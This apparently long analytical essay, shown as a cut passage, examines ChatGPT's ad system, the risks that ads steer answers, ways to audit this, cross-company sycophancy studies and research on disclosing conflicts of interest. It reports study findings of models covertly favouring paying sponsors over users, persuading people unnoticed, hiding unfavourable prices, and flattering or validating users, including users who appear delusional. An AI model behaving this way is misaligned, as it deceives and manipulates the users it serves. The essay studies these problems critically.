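The ad formats also changed. In January OpenAI planned to put ads at the bottom of answers. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad talk to a chatbot that a business has paid for (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). These ads give OpenAI a small reason to value the time people spend waiting. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* describes job listings that also mention video, "native"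 and conversational ads.

By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If the rate had never been higher than it was at the end of August, OpenAI had earned at most about $560 million from ads by then. To reach the 2026 goal, it would have had to earn nearly six times the end-of-August rate for the rest of the year.

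The 2030 goal is 100 times the August rate. Ad revenue is roughly the product of four numbers:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \text{conversations per user} \times \text{ads per conversation} \times \text{revenue per ad}$$

If OpenAI doubled the number of users who see ads, tripled the ads per conversation and quadrupled what it earns from each ad, its ad revenue would rise 24-fold, and each user would still have to hold about four times as many conversations to reach the goal. Other combinations would work, and OpenAI may miss the goal or abandon it. But anyone who knows the goal can see that it will be hard to reach without more use per person, whatever OpenAI says about time spent.

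OpenAI currently seems to have more ad space than it can sell. In November it signed deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While much of the space is empty, longer conversations add little revenue, and OpenAI would gain more from conversations that advertisers want to appear beside.

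### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI described its ad system in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the account. The main steps are these:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It searches an index for ads that roughly match.
3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
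4. Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, applies targeting and policy rules, and removes duplicates.
5. An auction chooses the ad and sets the price.
6. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

These services, models and code are separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, so an answer doesn't have to wait for an ad.

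OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes its ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's total. For example, suppose someone asks which boots to take on a walking holiday. A credit card company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.3, for a total of 1.5. An outdoor shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.7, for a total of 2.1. The shop wins and pays $2.14 per click, since $2.14 multiplied by 0.7 is about 1.5.

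This benefits both the user, who sees an ad for boots instead of one for a credit card, and OpenAI, which earns nothing from a pay-per-click ad that nobody clicks. The help page says the system aims to maximize "both advertiser and user value", but does not say how much weight each gets.

Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or ask OpenAI to find people who are likely to buy. By August, most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Charging per view rewards OpenAI for showing more ads, which requires more use, while charging per click rewards it for conversations in which people are ready to spend money. Disclosing the billing method is therefore useful because it suggests which kind of pressure to look for.

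Advertisers cannot see which conversations their ads match. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that OpenAI's own system writes the queries used for matching, and that the company has no plans to show advertisers results for individual prompts. Such reports could reveal what people ask, so withholding them protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which subjects earn the most. OpenAI could publish ad revenue by broad topic, such as travel or software, without exposing anyone's chats.

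### OpenAI's case for ads

OpenAI mainly argues that ads pay for access. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying, and every answer costs money to compute. Without ads, the company would probably have to set tighter limits or offer free users weaker models. People who dislike ads can buy a more expensive plan, or keep the free plan without ads and accept fewer messages a day. Few ad-funded products offer a free version without ads, and this one lets people avoid ads without giving up much.

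The company also argues that it has a strong interest in keeping its promises, because people use ChatGPT for important decisions only if they trust it. The August figures support this. A billion dollars a year from a billion weekly users is about $1 per user. If OpenAI doubled that by secretly favouring advertisers, it would gain another dollar per user a year. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year, so OpenAI would lose the gain if the resulting scandal drove away one Go subscriber for every 96 users.

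The same calculation is less reassuring if ads bring in $100 billion a year, or about $83 for each of 1.2 billion users. Doubling that revenue would bring OpenAI more than it could lose in Go subscriptions, unless most of its users had one. OpenAI would still have business customers and more expensive plans to protect, but the argument from trust will weaken if ads grow from a small business into a large one.

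It also assumes that users would notice a bias. They would not lose trust over a bias that none of them detected, so OpenAI's trust metrics would look just as good with it as without it.

### Two warnings, 28 years apart

Google's founders made the best-known argument against funding search with ads. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which describes their prototype search engine, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

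In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected that blatant bias, such as selling a place in the results, would provoke a backlash. They worried more about a search engine that ranked friendly companies slightly higher and their competitors slightly lower, because even experts would struggle to detect it. They also noted that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

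Google started selling ads two years later, labelling them and keeping them separate from its ordinary results, as OpenAI does now. Its history shows that a company can become very rich from ads while keeping that separation. It is weaker evidence on whether Brin and Page were right about subtle bias, which is hard to measure for the reason they gave. Their argument probably applies more strongly to a chatbot, because a chatbot often gives a single recommendation in its own words, whereas a search engine shows ten links that a user can compare.

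Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in the week the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought the program had no ulterior motive. Advertising based on these conversations, Hitzig argued, could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Hitzig did not regard ads as unethical in themselves and accepted that AI is expensive to run.

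Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually retreated from those promises. Hitzig predicted that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles but that later ones might not, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. As alternatives, Hitzig suggested charging business customers more to subsidize free access, or giving an independent body binding power over how the company uses personal data.

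This forecast is more useful than a general complaint about ads because it specifies an order of events. Events so far fit the first half of the forecast. OpenAI has changed where ads appear, how companies buy them and what they look like, but it has kept the rule about answers. We would expect the same if OpenAI means what it says, so the forecast will become informative only if OpenAI comes under pressure to change the rule.

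### Three ways ads could change ChatGPT

The phrase "ads influence the answers" covers at least three risks, which critics often treat as one. The January principles deal with them very differently.

| Kind of influence | Example | Do the principles rule it out? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid content in answers | A shop pays ChatGPT to recommend its boots | Yes | Recommendations that change when a campaign starts or stops; secret instructions to the model |
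| Steering towards topics that sell | Someone asks about a squeaky chair, and ChatGPT offers to compare new ones before it mentions oil | Partly | More shopping suggestions after ads arrive in a country; ad revenue among the metrics for launches |
| Pressure to increase use | ChatGPT flatters people so that they come back tomorrow | Only if the goal is time spent | Targets for daily users or messages; results of A/B tests |

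Paid recommendations would plainly break OpenAI's promise. They would also be risky for the company, since many employees and advertisers would have to know about them.

Steering could happen without anyone breaking the promise on purpose. Suppose two new versions of ChatGPT are rated equally helpful, but one earns 3% more from ads because it mentions products slightly more often. No advertiser has paid for any answer, and the ad system is still separate from the model. But if the managers who choose between the versions can see the revenue figure, they have a reason to pick the one that earns more. After several such choices, ChatGPT could be mentioning products noticeably more often. OpenAI's statement that it optimizes answers for helpfulness should rule this out, but only if ad revenue plays no part in its launch decisions.

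A slightly incomplete answer could also make more money than a good one if people click on the ad below it because the answer didn't help them. Bing's poor search results made more money than good ones.

The promise covers time spent in ChatGPT but not return visits or daily users, which OpenAI also tracks. Each return visit is now another chance to show an ad. A version of ChatGPT that people open six times a day for a minute each time would earn more from ads than one they open once a day for ten minutes, and it would still comply with the promise.

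Someone who knew only that ChatGPT carries ads would have reason to worry about all three kinds of influence. The principles make paid recommendations less likely, because breaking such a clear promise would invite lawsuits, but they do much less to reduce the risk of the other two.

### Experiments with sponsored answers

Researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products. A company could adopt the designs they tested, but these differ from the one OpenAI says it uses.

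Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave sponsored books better positions, people chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, they chose one 61.2% of the time.

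Most people did not notice that the chatbot was promoting anything. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten people detected them. A free book is a low-stakes choice, so people might resist more if they were choosing a mortgage. Still, the experiment seriously weakens the argument that a company would suffer from lost trust if it favoured sponsors, because people who don't notice the favouritism have no reason to trust the company less.

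With Sponsored Agents, people who click an ad know that a business is paying for the conversation that follows, but if labels do little to protect them, knowing this may not help much.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would favour a sponsor when a company wanted them to. Most of the models put the company's interests above the user's in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative 83% of the time. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, interrupted purchases to bring up a sponsored option 94% of the time. Qwen 3 Next hid prices that made the sponsor look bad 24% of the time.

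This suggests that models would be a weak safeguard if a company gave them such instructions, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI gives them to ChatGPT. A prompt was enough to produce this behavior, without the training that El and Zou used, and a company can change a prompt overnight. Publishing each version of ChatGPT's system prompt would make a sponsor much harder to hide.

A model writes the neutral introduction to each ad, and the experiments also show why it would be useful to know what that model is trained to achieve. If OpenAI ever rewarded it for clicks, its introductions would probably not stay neutral for long.

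### An audit of free and paid answers

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) argues that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. This is true of any single answer, but outsiders could learn more by comparing thousands of them.

The obvious comparison is between the free plan, which has ads, and Plus, which does not. Auditors could write 500 questions, half on subjects that attract advertisers, such as travel and software, and half on subjects where OpenAI does not allow ads. They would ask each question many times on new accounts of both kinds, on the same days and in the same country. Graders who did not know which account an answer came from would then record:

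- whether it named a brand, and whether that brand was advertising at the time
- whether it suggested buying something before a free solution
- whether it ended with a question or an offer that invited another message
- whether it agreed with a mistaken claim by the user

If ads affected the answers, the difference between the plans should be larger for subjects that attract advertisers. A difference of the same size on every subject would more likely mean that the plans use different models.

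Free accounts that have opted out of ads would make an even better comparison, since they differ from other free accounts mainly in the ads and the number of messages. Auditors could also collect answers in a country before and after ads arrive there. And they could buy ads for a harmless product, run them on randomly chosen days, and see whether ChatGPT recommended the product more often on those days. OpenAI suggests bids of $3 to $5 per click, so this would not cost much.

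Auditors need more answers to detect a smaller effect. If 20% of answers on ad-free accounts name an advertiser, auditors would need about 290 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%, and about 6,500 from each to detect a rise to 22%. It would therefore be possible to detect the small adjustment in favour of friendly companies that Brin and Page described, but it would take many answers.

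The audit would miss any change that affects every plan equally. If OpenAI released a more commercial version of ChatGPT to everyone, the audit would find no difference between free and paid answers. Auditors could look for a trend over time, or compare ChatGPT with assistants without ads, such as Anthropic's Claude, but models differ in so many ways that the cause would be hard to establish.

Auditors using new accounts would also miss anything that depends on the information ChatGPT has about a person, such as the targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues found in their experiments. Hitzig worries about people who have confided in ChatGPT for years, whom auditors can't easily imitate. Volunteers could donate their conversations, as participants in the Twitter audit shared their feeds, but the people with the most sensitive chats would be the least likely to volunteer.

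Single questions would also reveal little about pressure to increase use, which would appear over weeks in how often people return and why. Studying that would require OpenAI's product targets and A/B test results. The NYU centre wants regulators to require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the models. Auditors with access to the targets and test results could start by checking whether ad revenue is among the metrics OpenAI uses to choose the next version of ChatGPT.

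## Sycophancy compared across companies with different revenue models

An audit of ChatGPT can compare people who see ads with people who do not. Comparing companies is cruder, but it tests the argument about revenue models more directly. If a company's revenue model shapes its assistant, companies that depend on advertising should make more sycophantic assistants than companies that charge for the work a model does. Several studies have measured sycophancy in models from both kinds of company, and they support this prediction only weakly.

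### How six companies earn money

Anthropic has published detailed figures because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). It updated its prospectus on 2 November (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, mostly from usage, with a smaller part from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). The company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

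Earlier in 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the company's prospectus. But a company without ads can still need people to use its product more. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

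The table compares Anthropic with five other companies. The entries are broad, partly because Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, do not separately report what their assistants earn.

| Company | Income from its assistant or models | Other income of the company or its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees (about 80%), subscriptions | Little |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, usage fees, ads since February 2026 | Little |
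| Google | Subscriptions, usage fees, ads beside AI answers in search | Mostly advertising, also cloud computing |
| Meta | Little directly | Nearly all advertising |
| xAI | Subscriptions, usage fees | Ads on X; the rest of SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| DeepSeek (open-weight models) | Usage fees; anyone can download the models free | Its founder's hedge fund |

These businesses also overlap. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, therefore earns money from both Claude and its own assistant. SpaceX may receive as much as $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic for computing.

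Whether usage fees encourage sycophancy is unclear. Suppose a programmer shows Claude a flawed design. Praising it takes 300 tokens (the fragments of text that customers pay for), and explaining the flaw takes 900. If the programmer builds the flawed version, fixing it later takes another 20,000 tokens, so flattery brings in far more money. But a business that pays for those repairs may switch to another model, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Some customers also run consumer apps. If a companionship app pays Anthropic by the token, Anthropic earns more when the app's users talk for longer, even though Anthropic itself sells no ads.

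Usage fees probably reward accuracy more than advertising does, since many business customers lose money when an answer is wrong. A rough forecast is therefore that Anthropic's models will be the least sycophantic, Meta's the most, and OpenAI's somewhere between.

### Eleven models and a human baseline

The best-known measurements come from Cheng and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in Science in March 2026. They tested 11 models between March and August 2025. Four were proprietary: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. The other seven were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers measured how often a model affirmed something the user had done or planned to do, using three sets of prompts:

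- 3,027 requests for everyday advice, which came with answers from people. The people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.
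- 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed 47%.

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points and put the models' rate on everyday advice at about 87%.

The rates for the first and third sets leave out answers that took no explicit side. For a typical model, they cover 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A rate of 47% is therefore a share of the harmful statements on which a model took a side, not of all of them. The researchers counted the neutral answers in several other ways and still found that models affirmed users much more than people did.

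The Reddit result has a different weakness. Reddit had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong, so any disagreement with Reddit counted as siding with the user, even if the model was more lenient about everyone. Cheng and colleagues checked their results against the judgements of paid online workers, which helps, but those workers may also be stricter than a non-sycophantic model.

### Advice after a quarrel

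Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how people who got sycophantic responses differed from the others.

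| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had been told they were wrong apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been told they were right. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to either outcome. People trusted the reply less when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced them just as much.

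Even so, people preferred the sycophantic replies and trusted them more. In the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again.

The live chat experiment compared two models that were equally biased in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather talk to a friend who always takes their side than to one who always blames them, but many might prefer a fair-minded friend to either. The experiment didn't include a fair-minded model, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It is good evidence that sycophancy affects people's judgement, but weaker evidence that an honest assistant would lose customers.

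### Rankings by company

DarkBench, an early comparison that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, used 660 prompts to test 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six manipulative patterns. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates overall, but sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13% of responses. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate of trying to befriend and retain users, at 97%. Anyone could download that model, and Meta earned nothing from longer conversations when people ran it on their own computers.

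In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic reported that every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree. In the worst cases, models eventually validated the decisions of simulated users who seemed delusional, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI sold o3 and GPT-4.1 at the same time and in much the same way, so its revenue model cannot explain the difference between them.

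*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison. It avoids the problem of the human baseline by comparing each model with itself. The researchers first asked a model to comment on the narrator of a Reddit post as if the narrator were a stranger, then sent the same post as a message from the user. If the model criticized the stranger but not the user, it had withheld a judgement it was able to make.

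The paper tested seven models on 200 posts about conflicts. The last column below combines the paper's figures to show how often each model ended up telling the user they had behaved badly.

| Model | Company's main income | Criticized the stranger | Withheld that criticism from the user | Criticized the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usage fees | 94% | 27.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Subscriptions | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
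| Llama 3.3 70B | Advertising | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Claude withheld the least criticism of the seven models and Llama the most, which is consistent with the forecast based on revenue models. But a random ordering of the three companies would match that forecast one time in six. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama could also be due to chance, since each figure is based on fewer than 180 posts. Their order also reverses in the last column, where GPT-5 was less likely than Llama to criticize the user because it was more lenient towards everyone.

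Most of the models also withheld more criticism when the researchers told them that the user had recently been sad, lonely or distressed. On the posts about conflicts, this information raised Gemini's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. Tests that start each conversation without earlier context would not measure this effect.

The ranking is already somewhat old, because all seven models came out in 2024 or 2025. Even with newer models, a comparison of this kind would be weak evidence about revenue:

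| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Few companies | The seven models come from six companies, and only one of those companies, Anthropic, earns most of its money from usage fees and has published the figures |
| Mixed revenue | OpenAI trains models for subscribers, businesses and people who see ads |
| Different training | The models differ in size, age, training data and the instructions given to human raters |
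| Sycophancy almost everywhere | Even the best of the seven withheld more than a quarter of its criticism |

Researchers also tend to test models through the paid API, which has no ads and lacks the consumer app's instructions, memory and other features. If advertising affected only the app, these tests would not detect the effect.

### A common cause

Cheng and colleagues suggest why sycophancy is so widespread. If people prefer to hear that they are right, every business that depends on pleasing them has a reason to tell them so, whether it earns money from ads, subscriptions or usage fees. Even a company that gives its models away may want them to win users' votes on Chatbot Arena, because developers notice the winners. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

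On this account, the revenue model matters less than who judges the product. Companies with different revenue models could still differ in sycophancy, because the buyer of an assistant is not always its user. A hospital that buys an assistant for its doctors wants them to hear about their mistakes, even if the doctors would rather not. Charging businesses for usage might therefore weaken the incentive to flatter, provided that the businesses check the assistant's work rather than only asking staff whether they like it.

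Shared training methods could explain the same pattern. Most companies train on people's choices between answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that raters favour answers that agree with them. A company could copy this method, or train on another company's outputs, and end up with a sycophantic model without having any commercial reason to want one. The open-weight models support this explanation somewhat, since their makers often earn nothing when someone uses them. Both causes may also contribute, with training producing sycophancy and the market giving companies little reason to remove it.

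In either case, knowing how a company earns money would help an outsider predict that its assistant will be somewhat sycophantic, but not whether it will be more sycophantic than its competitors' assistants.

### Courtesy mistaken for sycophancy

Some of the measured differences between models may be differences in politeness rather than sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that popular tests fail to distinguish deferring to people from listening to them. In their example, a user likes a bad poem. An assistant that says it understands the appeal but thinks the poem has important flaws is receptive and still honest, while one that says it understands the appeal and finds the poem excellent is sycophantic. Tests based on validation, positive language or indirectness may penalize both replies.

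To check this, they took Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to sound more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time but scored considerably higher for sycophancy. Among ordinary replies that told the writer they were wrong, more receptive ones also tended to score as more sycophantic (a correlation of 0.64). This held for people and all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

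The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same verdict. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. For replies written by models, which were presumably more polite to begin with, the gain was only 0.13 points. People therefore like courteous criticism better than blunt criticism, but the researchers did not test whether they like it better than being told they are right, which a company worried about losing customers would need to know.

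This criticism applies most strongly to ELEPHANT, another test that Cheng helped to develop, which looks for validation and indirect language. It applies less to the Science paper, because that study counted whether a model endorsed the user's action. For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with only a verdict, which left no room for politeness but also made the exchange unlike a real conversation. Li and colleagues also had their judging model separate a reply's verdict from its tone. However, they counted a reply that only comforted the user as withholding criticism. Such a reply is sometimes evasive, but it can also be appropriate when a user describes a bad week without asking for a judgment.

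*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) identifies five ways earlier research measured sycophancy. One gives the model a description of the user and checks whether its answers shift to match. Another asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and counts how often the model backs down. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. A model could easily stick to its correct answers in arithmetic and still tell every user that their ex was to blame for a breakup, so a company could choose a test that makes its model look good. When a company reports a low rate of sycophancy, readers need to know which test it used and whether polite disagreement counted against the model.

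### Data for a real test

The main problem is that there are too few companies to compare, and testing more prompts would not fix it. Suppose sycophancy rates vary between companies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for reasons unrelated to revenue, and advertising adds 5 points. Researchers would need about 40 companies with ads and 40 without to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and there are not that many serious developers of large models.

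Researchers could learn more by measuring how each assistant's sycophancy rate changes over time. If the rate normally drifts by only about 3 points over the period in which some companies introduce ads, about seven companies in each group would be enough. Companies would have to keep old versions available to researchers, or researchers would have to run the same test every month, starting well before a company changes its business. Researchers would also need to know when ads or new prices began to influence training and launch decisions, which may be months before users see them.

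Open-weight models allow another test. Many companies adapt the same free model for different products, such as a companion app with advertising and a coding tool that charges by usage. Researchers could measure sycophancy in the original model and in each company's version. Because the versions share a starting point, differences between them must come from what the companies did afterwards. With a few dozen such products, researchers could check whether those that carry ads had moved further towards agreeing with users than those that charge businesses. The companies would have to disclose which model they started from and allow tests of the finished product, including its instructions and memory.

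For either test, companies would have to report revenue by product instead of for the whole business, along with the targets of each product's team. A company-wide figure such as "Anthropic earns 80% of its revenue from usage fees" doesn't show how a particular product makes money. To predict how the Claude app treats a lonely subscriber, a researcher would want to know how much of the app's income comes from renewals, whether its team has a renewal target, and whether the version subscribers use had the same training as the one businesses buy.

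## How people respond when incentives are disclosed

A researcher could use such figures to forecast how an assistant will behave, but most disclosure rules aim to let ordinary people protect themselves. A patient who knows that a drug company pays her doctor, for example, can treat the doctor's advice with more caution. Researchers have tested this idea for two decades in laboratories, medicine and restaurants, and more recently on chatbots.

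### Coin jars and conflicted advisers

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students play a game in which estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator in writing.

Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers earned money on the same terms. The rest earned more when their estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. If a jar held $18 and the estimator guessed $24, the estimator earned nothing and the adviser earned $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note under the suggestion, in large bold type, about how the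 adviser was paid.

The averages below come from the dissertation of the same title by Cain.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
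| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates without the note and $7.10 above them with it. Estimators moved further from the advice when they saw the note, but only by about $2.50, while the suggestions had risen by $4. They ended up with larger errors and less money. (The differences in pay just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the difference in error is well within it.)

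Individual guesses were further from the truth with disclosure, even though the average guess was close to the jars' average value of $18.16. The average was close because students tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to offset this. For the same reason, an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice often moved away from the right answer.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people had better information about. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when their conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. This time, discounting the advice tended to make the estimators' guesses more accurate, but they still earned less when they knew about the conflict.

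### Why the warning backfired

The researchers suggest that advisers may feel licensed to exaggerate because the other person "has been warned", and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Estimators, they argue, discount too little. Even people who distrust a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, a habit psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down had no significant effect.

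Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, review follow-up experiments on moral licence and deliberate exaggeration. People judged it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict of interest, which supports the idea that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence to mislead. The evidence on deliberate exaggeration is mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice when they expected people to discount it.

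Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they trust less. In one experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice rolls for prizes, and some advisers would profit if the other person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people took it if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% took it if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. People who were told trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable refusing it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict privately, or when people could choose in private or after a delay.

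Disclosure's harm to listeners is less certain than its effect on advisers. Sunita Sah directly replicated a later paper on the same question, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and found little or no sign that disclosure made people guess higher, become less accurate or discount the advice more.

### Conditions that help

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can lose their reputation, when listeners can punish bad advice, or when advisers have strong professional norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so feedback soon exposed them. Doctors who take money from a drug company usually believe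 the drug works, and a patient who gets worse can't tell whether the advice was biased or unlucky.

This objection is persuasive and also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot tells a user that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, he will probably never learn what a better adviser would have told him.

Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. But disclosure could hurt them when the conflicted advice was not biased, because they discounted good advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a second opinion worked only under nearly perfect conditions, when people received both opinions at the same time, labels showed which one was biased, and the biased advice was visibly biased.

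Competition between advisers may achieve more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. Competition may help less with chatbots, since users tend to prefer sycophantic ones.

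### Public registers of payments to doctors

Drug companies in the United States paid doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, in forms such as meals, travel and speaking fees. Massachusetts introduced a disclosure law in 2009. A federal law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, has required companies nationwide to report these payments since August 2013, and a public website, Open Payments, has listed them since September 2014. Because disclosure began at different times in different states, researchers can compare places with and without it.

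The best evidence of a benefit comes from Massachusetts. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* compared prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in five states over four years. After the disclosure law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than doctors elsewhere, especially if they had prescribed many before. The effect began before the state released any data, so patients' reactions to the data can't have caused it. Some doctors probably changed their behaviour because they did not want to appear biased.

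A second study, *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020), compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found fewer prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics after drug company payments were disclosed. Prescriptions for brand-name drugs fell most, but those for generics fell too. Manchanda suggested that some doctors might now be prescribing too little (University of Michigan news release, republished by Medical Xpress as *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, 2017). A doctor who wants to look unbiased may avoid a drug that a patient needs.

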